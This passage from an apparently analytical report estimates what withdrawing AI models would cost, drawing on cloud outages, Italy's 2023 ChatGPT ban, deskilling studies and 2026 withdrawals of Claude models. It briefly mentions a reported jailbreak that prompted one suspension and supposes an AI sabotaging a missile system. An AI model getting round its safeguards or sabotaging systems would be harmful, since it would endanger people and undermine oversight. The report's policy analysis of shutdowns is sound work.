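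| Expected end | Hours or days | Known if the order sets a date | Unknown, perhaps never |
| Restart | Engineers must find and repair the fault | The developer turns the model back on | Developers turn the models back on, but some customers have rebuilt without them |

### Why an outage can cost more than withdrawing a model

CrowdStrike's update crashed whole computers, so hospital staff could not open patient records, email or spreadsheets on them, even though nothing was wrong with those programs. Withdrawing a language model leaves those programs running. A doctor loses the program that drafts her notes, but she can still open the records and type the notes herself.

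The Microsoft outage is a closer comparison, because people lost only some programs and their computers kept working. Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* reports that CyberCube kept its estimate of insured losses low partly because companies quickly found other ways to communicate. Jon Laux, CyberCube's head of product and analytics, said some layers of technology matter much more than others to a company's daily work. For most companies today, a writing assistant probably matters less than email.

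Email was also hard to replace. Bracewell's *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026), a law firm's guide to insurance claims, explains that Teams and SharePoint could switch away from the failed servers, but Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook, could not. A company can't move thousands of mailboxes to another provider in an afternoon, but if it loses one AI model, it may be able to send the same requests to a rival's.

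Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not work because the defect had been in place for months. By contrast, if a government withdraws a model and then finds that hospitals cannot cope, it can let the developer turn the model back on, as long as the developer has kept the weights and the servers. This limits the loss from a mistaken shutdown. Nobody would have to repair customers' computers one at a time, as technicians did after the CrowdStrike outage.

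Outage estimates may also count work that people did later. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones por la caída* (2026) reports that Marsh Re, a reinsurance broker, thought much of the harm from the Microsoft outage was delay. Much of the work language models do, such as drafting, summarising and writing code, can wait a day.

### Why a wide or lasting shutdown can cost more than an outage

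People postpone work during an outage because they expect the service to return. An accountant can leave a report until Monday, but if the software never returns, she and everyone else in the office have to find another way to do their work. Temporary arrangements such as overtime also can't continue indefinitely.

Expecting an outage to end soon also discourages people from switching to an alternative, which makes outages an even worse guide to the cost of a permanent shutdown. Hardly any company would change its email provider during a failure it expects to end the same day, so the first day of an outage shows what people lose while they wait. In a permanent shutdown, they would know that waiting was pointless and could start looking for a replacement immediately.

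Recent outages were also mild by insurers' standards. CyberCube said the CrowdStrike failure might be the largest single loss in the history of cyber insurance, but was far smaller than the losses that leading insurers hold capital to survive (Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, 2024).

Rival services stayed up during these outages, whereas an order to shut down all frontier models would stop the rivals too. Lloyd's *Cloud Down* (2018), which models cloud failures, assumes that a company using two content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to readers, loses nothing when one fails, because its traffic moves to the other. Two separate failures would therefore cost the company nothing, but if both networks failed together, its website would go down. Similarly, the costs of withdrawing each AI model while the others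 stayed available could add up to much less than the cost of withdrawing them all at once.

Lloyd's makes the opposite point about services that people use together, whose joint failure costs less than the sum of two separate failures. Editing a document on a colleague's computer requires both a word processor and a working network, so an employee who has already lost one loses nothing more on that task when the other fails. Competing language models are mostly alternatives to each other, like the delivery networks. But a program that uses one model to write code and another to check it needs both, and removing either would stop it.

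An outage also has little effect on what investors expect AI companies to earn. A permanent ban on frontier models would destroy most of those expected earnings, along with much of the value of the data centres that run the models. Adding the fall in share prices to the output that customers lose would count part of the loss twice, because share prices reflect future profits from selling the same services. But if the fall made banks lend less and households spend less, it could cause a recession, and none of the outage estimates includes such an effect.

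### Why losses do not simply grow with time

Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND asked whether a ten-hour outage costs ten times as much as a one-hour outage, or more, or less. He expected the insurance claims from Microsoft's unusually long outage to help answer the question (Daly, 2026, *Why the Microsoft Outage Will Test Cyber Insurance Policies*).

In Lloyd's model, the central estimate of the loss if the largest American cloud provider failed was $5.9 billion for an outage of half a day to a day, $14.7 billion for three to six days, and $23.8 billion for five and a half to 11 days. Using the midpoint of each range, the average cost per day falls from $7.9 billion to $3.3 billion and then $2.9 billion.

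Much of this fall comes from the cost of recovery. Lloyd's assumed that companies would take between one and seven days to return to normal after the cloud came back, however long it had been down, so short outages have a higher recovery cost per day of downtime. CyberCube's *Stress Testing the Cloud* notes a similar delay after Amazon's failure in 2025, when customers' systems were still slow after Amazon had declared its services restored. An AI model that returns unchanged would probably leave less to repair, so the daily cost of a shutdown might fall less steeply than Lloyd's figures suggest.

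Backup plans account for the rest of the fall. Lloyd's assumed that 44% of companies with turnover above $1 billion would have a backup running on the first day, and 80% within a week. For smaller companies, the figures were 27% and 50%. A working backup, which could be another cloud or paper, cut the loss by 30% to 50%.

Doubling the length of an outage can also more than double the losses. Lloyd's assumed that manufacturers would lose nothing for the first 12 hours because they hold stock, so all their losses from a one-day outage would come in the second half of the day. A law firm can do without its software until the day a court filing is due. A small company with two months' cash might survive a two-month shutdown but go bankrupt in the third month.

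The daily cost of an outage therefore can't simply be multiplied by the number of days to estimate the cost of a longer shutdown. The daily cost could rise as stocks run out, fall as companies find substitutes, and rise again if those substitutes prove temporary. Economists expect the fall because inputs become easier to replace over time, but that depends on a replacement being available.

### Why the published figures are hard to compare

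Some outage figures count only insured losses, which are a poor guide to the cost of an AI shutdown because waiting periods and exclusions leave out much of the damage. Many companies also have no cyber insurance, according to finanzen.at's *Microsoft-Ausfall und die Folgen* (2026).

Insurers may pay an even smaller share when the cause is AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that some insurers exclude any single AI failure that hits many customers at once. It cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. If such exclusions also apply to a shutdown ordered by a government, insurers could cover a smaller share of the harm when the shutdown affects more customers.

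Estimates also differ in whether they subtract compensation and savings. CyberCube expected Amazon's reimbursements to limit what insurers paid in 2025, but reimbursements, like Microsoft's credits, only shift part of the loss to the provider.

An AI shutdown would raise the same problem on a larger scale, because customers would stop paying for the model. Suppose the bank from earlier sections spends $10 million on staff to replace an assistant that cost it $3 million a year. The bank and the developer are together $10 million worse off, not $13 million, because the bank saves the $3 million that the developer loses. The combined loss is smaller still once the developer's savings on computing are included.

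The figures also cover different places and companies. Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate covers the Fortune 500, and its rough worldwide estimate is nearly three times as high. In Lloyd's model of a three-to-six-day cloud failure, the 1,000 largest American companies bear only 37% of the country's losses, so a figure for large companies leaves out most of the losses.

Counting the organisations affected is not a reliable way to estimate the cost of an outage. The modelling company Moody's found that Amazon's outage affected business and professional services most widely, but retail contributed most to the insured losses. Moody's central estimate of US insured losses, given by Ali in *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage*, was $22 million, far below the top of CyberCube's range.

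Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) advises insurers not to rely only on the CrowdStrike outage when they model future cloud failures, because companies ran CrowdStrike's software on their own premises as well as in the cloud. The difference can matter a lot for manufacturers, who suffer more than half of the total loss in Lloyd's model of a cloud failure but less than 1% in Parametrix's estimate for CrowdStrike. Part of that gap comes from the different methods used, but an analyst who used either event to predict the other would still have misjudged losses in the country's largest industry. Losing an AI model would resemble the CrowdStrike outage even less than a cloud failure does.

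### Adjusting an outage figure for an AI model

The CrowdStrike figure can still show which facts matter most. Suppose officials want a rough idea of what withdrawing one widely used model would cost the Fortune 500, and they start from Parametrix's $5.4 billion. They could calculate

loss = daily cost of the outage × share of work × share not recovered × days

Every number after the $5.4 billion is an assumption:

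- **Daily cost:** the loss fell evenly over five days, as long as Delta's cancellations lasted, so it was $1.08 billion a day.
- **Share of work:** withdrawing the model stops 10% as much work as CrowdStrike's update did. Plausible values run from 2% to 30%.
- **Fallback:** other models, software and staff recover 60% of that work, with a plausible range of 90% down to 20%. The low end matches Lloyd's assumptions for smaller companies in a cloud failure, where half have a backup and it saves 40% on average.
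- **Duration:** customers wait 30 days for a full replacement, with a range of two to 90 days. The order itself may last much longer.
- **Cost of the work:** the work that stops is as valuable as the work that CrowdStrike's update stopped, and the loss grows in proportion to time.

With the middle values, the loss is $1.08 billion × 0.10 × 0.40 × 30, or about $1.3 billion. That is roughly a quarter of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage, even though the disruption lasts six times as long. The next table shows the loss when each assumption changes separately and when all three change together.

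| Assumption changed | Favourable value | Loss | Unfavourable value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work | 2% | $260 million | 30% | $3.9 billion |
| Share the fallback recovers | 90% | $320 million | 20% | $2.6 billion |
| Days until replacement | 2 | $86 million | 90 | $3.9 billion |
| All three | As above | $4.3 million | As above | $23 billion |

The highest result is 5,400 times the lowest. Together, the unfavourable values fit a shutdown of all frontier models better than a shutdown of one, because a customer who could switch to a rival's model would rarely need 90 days or recover only 20% of the work.

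The share of work is particularly hard to measure. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. Questionnaires help, but companies change how they use AI so quickly that even honest answers soon go out of date. The share that a fallback recovers is easier to study, because researchers can watch what people do when they lose access.

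The middle estimate also depends on how the fallback performs over time. If the fallback recovers 60% of the work for two weeks and then only 30%, the estimate rises from $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. If a second model takes over completely after a week, the estimate falls to $300 million.

If the first assumption is wrong and nearly all of the $5.4 billion CrowdStrike loss fell on the first day, every result would be five times higher. The middle estimate would then be $6.5 billion, more than the outage cost. The last assumption probably makes the results too high, because CrowdStrike's update grounded flights and crashed hospital computers, while people mostly use language models for drafting and advice.

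These results can replace the invented costs in the earlier rule for when to act. If a shutdown would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster, a shutdown costing $1.3 billion would be justified once the disaster was more than 0.13% likely, and one costing $23 billion once it was more than 2.3% likely. The cost rises to $324 billion, and the threshold to 32%, if one starts from Parametrix's worldwide figure of $15 billion, assumes that all of it fell on one day, and keeps every unfavourable value. That is still well short of the 100% that the strong claim requires, but officials who had to be 32% sure of a disaster might wait a long time before acting.

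## Studies of people and firms that lost access to AI

That calculation used an assumed value for the share of work that a fallback recovers, but researchers have had several chances to observe this share. One of the earliest came when a government blocked ChatGPT.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data used in training. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. ChatGPT was only a few months old and far weaker than today's models, so the episode is better evidence of how people react to a ban than of how much harm one would do now.

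Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on the code-sharing website GitHub. They measured how many published a release, a finished version of a program that others can download, on a given day. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, they compared the Monday and Tuesday before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it. The share publishing a release rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by 1.0 point in Italy. From this difference, they estimate that the ban lowered the Italian share by 1.2 points, half of the usual 2.4%. They found no significant effect from the Wednesday onwards.

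About 960 Italians in the sample listed an organisation, and only about 23 of them would normally publish a release on a given day. The estimated fall of half therefore means about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day, for two days. Neither broader measures of coding activity nor the output of programmers who listed no organisation changed significantly.

The result changed when the same economists revised the paper. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. Overall output no longer changed significantly. But the share of Italian programmers who closed an "issue" (a bug report or request) on a given day fell by about a third, from a usual 1.4%.

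Without ChatGPT, programmers with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect. They also allow that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. Neither explanation is much help in predicting the effects of losing a 2026 model, which makes fewer programming mistakes.

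*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the ban, estimates that Italian users' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. The fall was probably larger for those who lost access to ChatGPT, because the average includes users who got around the block. If a quarter of users did, the fall among the rest would be 11.6%.

Italians could easily get around the ban. On its first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, rose by nearly a tenth over the week. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the two-day dip was due to the time people spent finding a way around the ban. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, and chatbots such as Claude and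 Bard.

The ban also affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. During the ban, the analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to the foreign analysts. Investors in those companies could still read the foreign forecasts, so they probably lost less than the drop in the Italian analysts' output suggests.

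### ChatGPT outages and the stock market

ChatGPT also had repeated outages in 2023, which let researchers study how investors traded without it for a few hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that share trading fell significantly during outages. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reported that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023. Trading fell more in the shares of companies that had just published news, presumably because traders had been using ChatGPT to read the announcements.

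WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research on whether people's trades matched the signals an AI tool would give. Retail investors' trades began to match those signals almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and stopped matching them during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had followed similar signals for years before ChatGPT existed, apparently using AI tools of their own.

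A 6% fall in trading does not mean a 6% loss, because somebody who can't buy a share this afternoon can buy it tomorrow, and much of what one trader gains by acting faster comes from another trader. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports that prices take longer to reflect new information during an outage, which is the clearer harm to everyone else.

Individual firms may have more at stake. Hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points a year higher than those that did not, according to *Generative AI and Asset Management*, which uses ChatGPT outages to check that AI caused the difference. Such a fund would have good reason to lobby against a shutdown, even if some of its gains came at other investors' expense.

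Outages might also do some good if ChatGPT leads small investors to herd, or make the same trades at once, because an outage would interrupt the herding. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses outages to study whether ChatGPT has this effect. Cheng told Lee that a market in which nearly everyone used one tool would have only "one voice". But he thought fears that one tool's failure could shut down the market were unwarranted, because large institutions also use its competitors.

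### When coding tools fail

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a list of failures at 30 providers of AI and related computer services since January 2025. It includes 175 disruptions at OpenAI that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day, averaging about five hours. Anthropic had 303 such disruptions, averaging just under three hours. Companies that build on these models have therefore had a lot of practice coping without them, although some of the disruptions may have slowed a service rather than stopped it.

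Wu then examined people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that anyone can read). Developers have to put a new program on the ledger before it can trade, so Wu could see when they released new programs and whether the old ones kept working. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of normal. It was 82% the next day, 66% two days after the disruption and 123% three days after.

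According to Wu, the second dip occurs because an outage delays both releases in final testing, which are due that day, and releases still being written, which are due two days later. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. An eight-hour outage therefore reduced releases by roughly six-tenths of a normal day's total, although developers may have caught up later.

The estimates are imprecise because developers released fewer than four of these trading programs a day. The 95% confidence interval for the first day runs from 49% to 92% of normal, and the rebound on the last day could be due to chance. Wu also could not see who was using AI. The same accounts released other kinds of programs at close to the normal rate, which Wu takes as evidence that the outage, rather than a general slowdown, delayed the trading programs. That near-normal rate is slightly puzzling if developers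 use AI for all their code, unless most of the other programs were routine copies.

The results were less consistent on Base, a second blockchain. The number of new programs that developers published directly fell to 76% of normal during OpenAI's outages, and a similar measure fell to 73% during GitHub Copilot's. But Wu found no fall in new trading programs across the combined outages of all 17 AI developers in the register, possibly because few of these programmers use the smaller providers.

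Programs that were already running kept running during the outages. Trades that profit from price differences between exchanges ran at 99% of normal on Ethereum. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were well below normal, but the timing of the shortfall did not clearly match the outages, and Wu did not explain it.

These trading programs act within milliseconds, while a language model in the cloud takes seconds to answer, so they don't use one while trading. Shutting down the language model would not interrupt them, but it would immediately stop the bank's customer-service assistant.

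Losing an AI coding tool may not always slow people down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR studied 16 programmers as they completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, and the programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the result may have reversed. But the programmers believed that AI had made them faster, and people asked what they would lose in a shutdown could similarly overestimate how much AI helps them.

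Other research on coding assistants does not agree on how much they add to productivity, so any estimate of what programmers would lose without them is uncertain. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study uses five of them. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

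### Whether skills fade

People who lose access to an AI tool may keep some of what they learned from it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept up the faster pace they had reached with it.

Some doctors, by contrast, may have become worse at working without AI after they started using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced such a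 program with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Those examinations were not randomly assigned, so the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the decline. For example, if the centres tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The decline remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors, but an adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

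*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Norway that more closely resembles a shutdown. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table compares their results with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | What counted as a detection | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
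|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | An adenoma | 28.4% | Not part of this comparison | 22.4%, while still using AI for other patients |
| 6 experienced, Norway | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after losing the program than before getting it. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps than at the start, five found more and two found about the same number. In Poland, the odds of a detection fell by 31% after adjustment. The estimate for the experienced Norwegians is a 7% fall, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This result fits little or no loss of skill better than a loss as large as the Polish estimate.

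Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it and had time to readjust. If so, a hospital might miss more adenomas in the first weeks after a shutdown and then recover. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the program, so perhaps they never relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

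Fading skills make a shutdown more disruptive, and the problem could be worse for people who have never worked without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found instead that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily account for the result.

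These colonoscopy programs are specialised image software, so withdrawing a frontier model would not affect them. But the same loss of attention could affect other work. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less around the screen when the program was on. A programmer who trusts an AI's code might likewise read it less carefully. However, doctors who use these programs still perform the whole examination and so keep practising, whereas programmers get much less practice when an agent writes and tests all the code.

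### Longer and wider withdrawals

The Italian ban and the outages show that most people cope with losing one AI service for a few days. They wait, use a competitor, get around the block by hiding their location, or do the work themselves. How much each of these helped is unclear, and a wider shutdown would remove some of them. For example, hiding one's location does not restore access if the developer stops serving a model to everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

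Companies also had only a few months to reorganise around ChatGPT before Italy banned it, so their other ways of doing the work were still mostly intact. The ban therefore cannot show what would happen after years of reliance.

The effect of a worldwide shutdown would be difficult to measure even while it was happening. The estimates for Italy depend on comparing Italians with people in countries that still had ChatGPT. If everyone lost AI at once, researchers could only compare output before and after, and, as in the Polish study, they would have trouble separating the effect of the shutdown from other changes.

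If Italian firms lose orders to French ones during a ban, comparing the two countries overstates the loss to Europe as a whole. In a worldwide shutdown, French firms would lose their AI too, so fewer orders would move, but no one could take on the work Italian firms left unfinished.

A company could learn more by taking AI away from a randomly chosen tenth of its staff for a month. It would find out which skills they had lost, and whether their output recovered after the first week or kept falling as they tired. But the rest of the staff would still have AI and could quietly help them.

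## AI models withdrawn in 2026

Three withdrawals in 2026 involved models far more capable than the version of ChatGPT that Italy blocked, though real withdrawals are less controlled than an experiment. In February the US government told its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In June it forced Anthropic to disable two new Claude models for everyone. In September OpenAI halted work on its own most capable models.

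### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model built for agents doing long tasks. It was the most capable model the company had put on general sale. Customers could use it the same day through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was not on general sale.

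Late on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the department used export controls and that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It presumably had no quick way to check its users' citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

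Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. The programmer Simon Willison described running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The model answered at 9:57 p.m. and failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later. Willison received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, which remained available, as did the company's other models.

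By Anthropic's account, the government acted on little evidence. InfoQ cites reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter contained no details and officials had described the problem only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do.

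Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It apologised for the disruption but did not argue that customers would be unable to cope.

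Most customers probably coped easily, because they had used Fable 5 for three days at most and still had their earlier arrangements in place. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to it and $50 per million it produced, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Customers who went back to the older model paid less per token but probably got worse results on difficult work. The worst affected were customers whose agents were halfway through a long job at 9:59 p.m.

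At least one large company, Microsoft, had already given up some of its access voluntarily. Within about a day of the launch, it removed Fable 5 from the models its employees could choose in Copilot, its AI assistant. Anthropic insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days, which conflicted with Microsoft's internal rules.

Anthropic did not say what the shutdown cost. The formula used earlier to adapt the CrowdStrike estimate gives a very rough figure of $39 million for the Fortune 500 over the eighteen days without the model. This uses the most favourable values considered earlier, with the model doing 2% as much work as CrowdStrike's update stopped and the fallback recovering 90% of it. The real cost was probably lower, because few companies can reorganise much of their work around a new model in three days. A $39 million shutdown that was certain to prevent a $1 trillion disaster would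 be worth ordering if the disaster were at least about 0.004% likely. Officials can therefore reasonably withdraw a very new model on weak evidence, although this does not show that the evidence in this case was good enough.

Losing Mythos 5 may have mattered more to the few organisations that had it. Anthropic says that by late May its security partners had used a Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in a month. The directive exempted Anthropic's earlier models, so whether it interrupted that work depends on how many partners had moved to Mythos 5.

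David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and that Fable would return to general release as soon as possible. The Commerce Department lifted the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Customers who had read Sacks's remarks had a reason to wait, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a permanent ban.

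### Claude at the Pentagon

The US military had much more to lose. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, and that the military had used it during the January raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had announced its $200 million defence contract in July 2025, so this reliance developed in well under a year.

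The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nobody claimed that Claude had escaped human control, and the dispute was about whether a supplier could limit how the military used its product. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing systems (Mondaq, *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for foreign suppliers.

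Hegseth first said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice a few days later was narrower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, cancelled its agreement with Anthropic, so civilian agencies also lost their usual way of buying Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the national laboratories had all tried Claude or built it into their work.

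On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that her memo applied to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

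Davies called the risk "unacceptable", yet Claude was to stay in use for up to six months, including in the war with Iran. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's technology, explained why it could not be removed immediately: "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop" (The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations, and offered to help with a smooth transition.

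The delay is good evidence for the weak claim, because the military would have had little reason to wait if it had not relied on Claude. But officials may also have been willing to wait because they did not expect Claude to do harm in the meantime. If they had thought it was about to sabotage a missile system, they might have accepted the disruption and removed it that day.

#### Forecasts and resistance

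Estimates of how long the replacement would take varied widely. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A contractor told Reuters, in a report published by Air Force Times, that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

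Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets and missiles, predicted "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Colonel Arlon Smith told the defence publication Janes on 20 March that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets.

Many of the people who used Claude did not want to give it up. One contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's IT staff hated the decision because they had only just persuaded military users to trust AI. He considered Claude the best model and said that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave different answers to the same question. Some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to automate their work. The head of IT at one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government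 would settle before the deadline.

This resistance is to be expected if dependence on AI deters shutdown, but it came mostly from people with little power to reverse the order. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Contractors had to choose between rebuilding around a rival's model and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Planning to restore Claude makes sense if the ban might end soon, but it leaves a company with a worse replacement if the ban is permanent.

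Users mainly described losing time. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and expected to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Palantir, the company behind Maven, had used Claude Code to build some of the platform's instructions and workflows, so it had to connect another model and rebuild parts of the software. Nobody quoted in the Reuters report estimated the total losses, and some people who liked Claude may have exaggerated their anonymous complaints.

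Anthropic stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, though much of that money would presumably go to its competitors.

#### Whether the Pentagon met its deadline

In early June, the military was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael said about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that Maven had switched "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A spokesperson later confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, eight months after the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

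The Pentagon therefore missed its deadline by about two months at most, finishing roughly eight months after Trump's order. Saunders had estimated 12 to 18 months, but that was for replacing whole systems, and Palantir could keep most of Maven and change the model inside it. The military also had unusual advantages, including a large budget and three competing developers eager for the work.

Staff could comply by moving a task from Claude to another model, doing it by hand or dropping it, and Michael's 90% figure doesn't show how often they did each. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. As the official defending the change, he had an incentive to praise the replacements. But he and the contractor who complained about Grok in March could both be right, because developers released better models in the meantime.

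Another official told Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. Losing Claude does not explain the whole difference, because the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, which does not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Those features would probably matter more to this official than which company supplies the model.

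#### The court cases

Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was illegally punishing it for its views. The Pentagon had used two laws, so the company had to win under both. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under one of them on 27 August, six months after Trump's order. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other on 25 September, by two votes to one.

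The second ruling was enough to keep the ban in force for military contractors, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published in November 2026, reports that Anthropic has challenged it. The military has already moved to other models and may not want to move back even if Anthropic eventually wins. Most of the replacement was probably complete by the time Lin ruled.

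Politicians and policy experts also objected to the designation but did not stop it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called it a gift to America's adversaries. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thought it would make the best technology harder for the military to buy.

The military's reliance on a single company slowed the removal of Claude, but the government's case also treated that reliance as part of the reason to remove it. The appeals court read the law as covering a supplier that could deny or limit functions the government considers necessary, and such limits would matter more the more the military relied on Claude. Hegseth likewise said that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Michael told reporters that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the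 dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its rivals.
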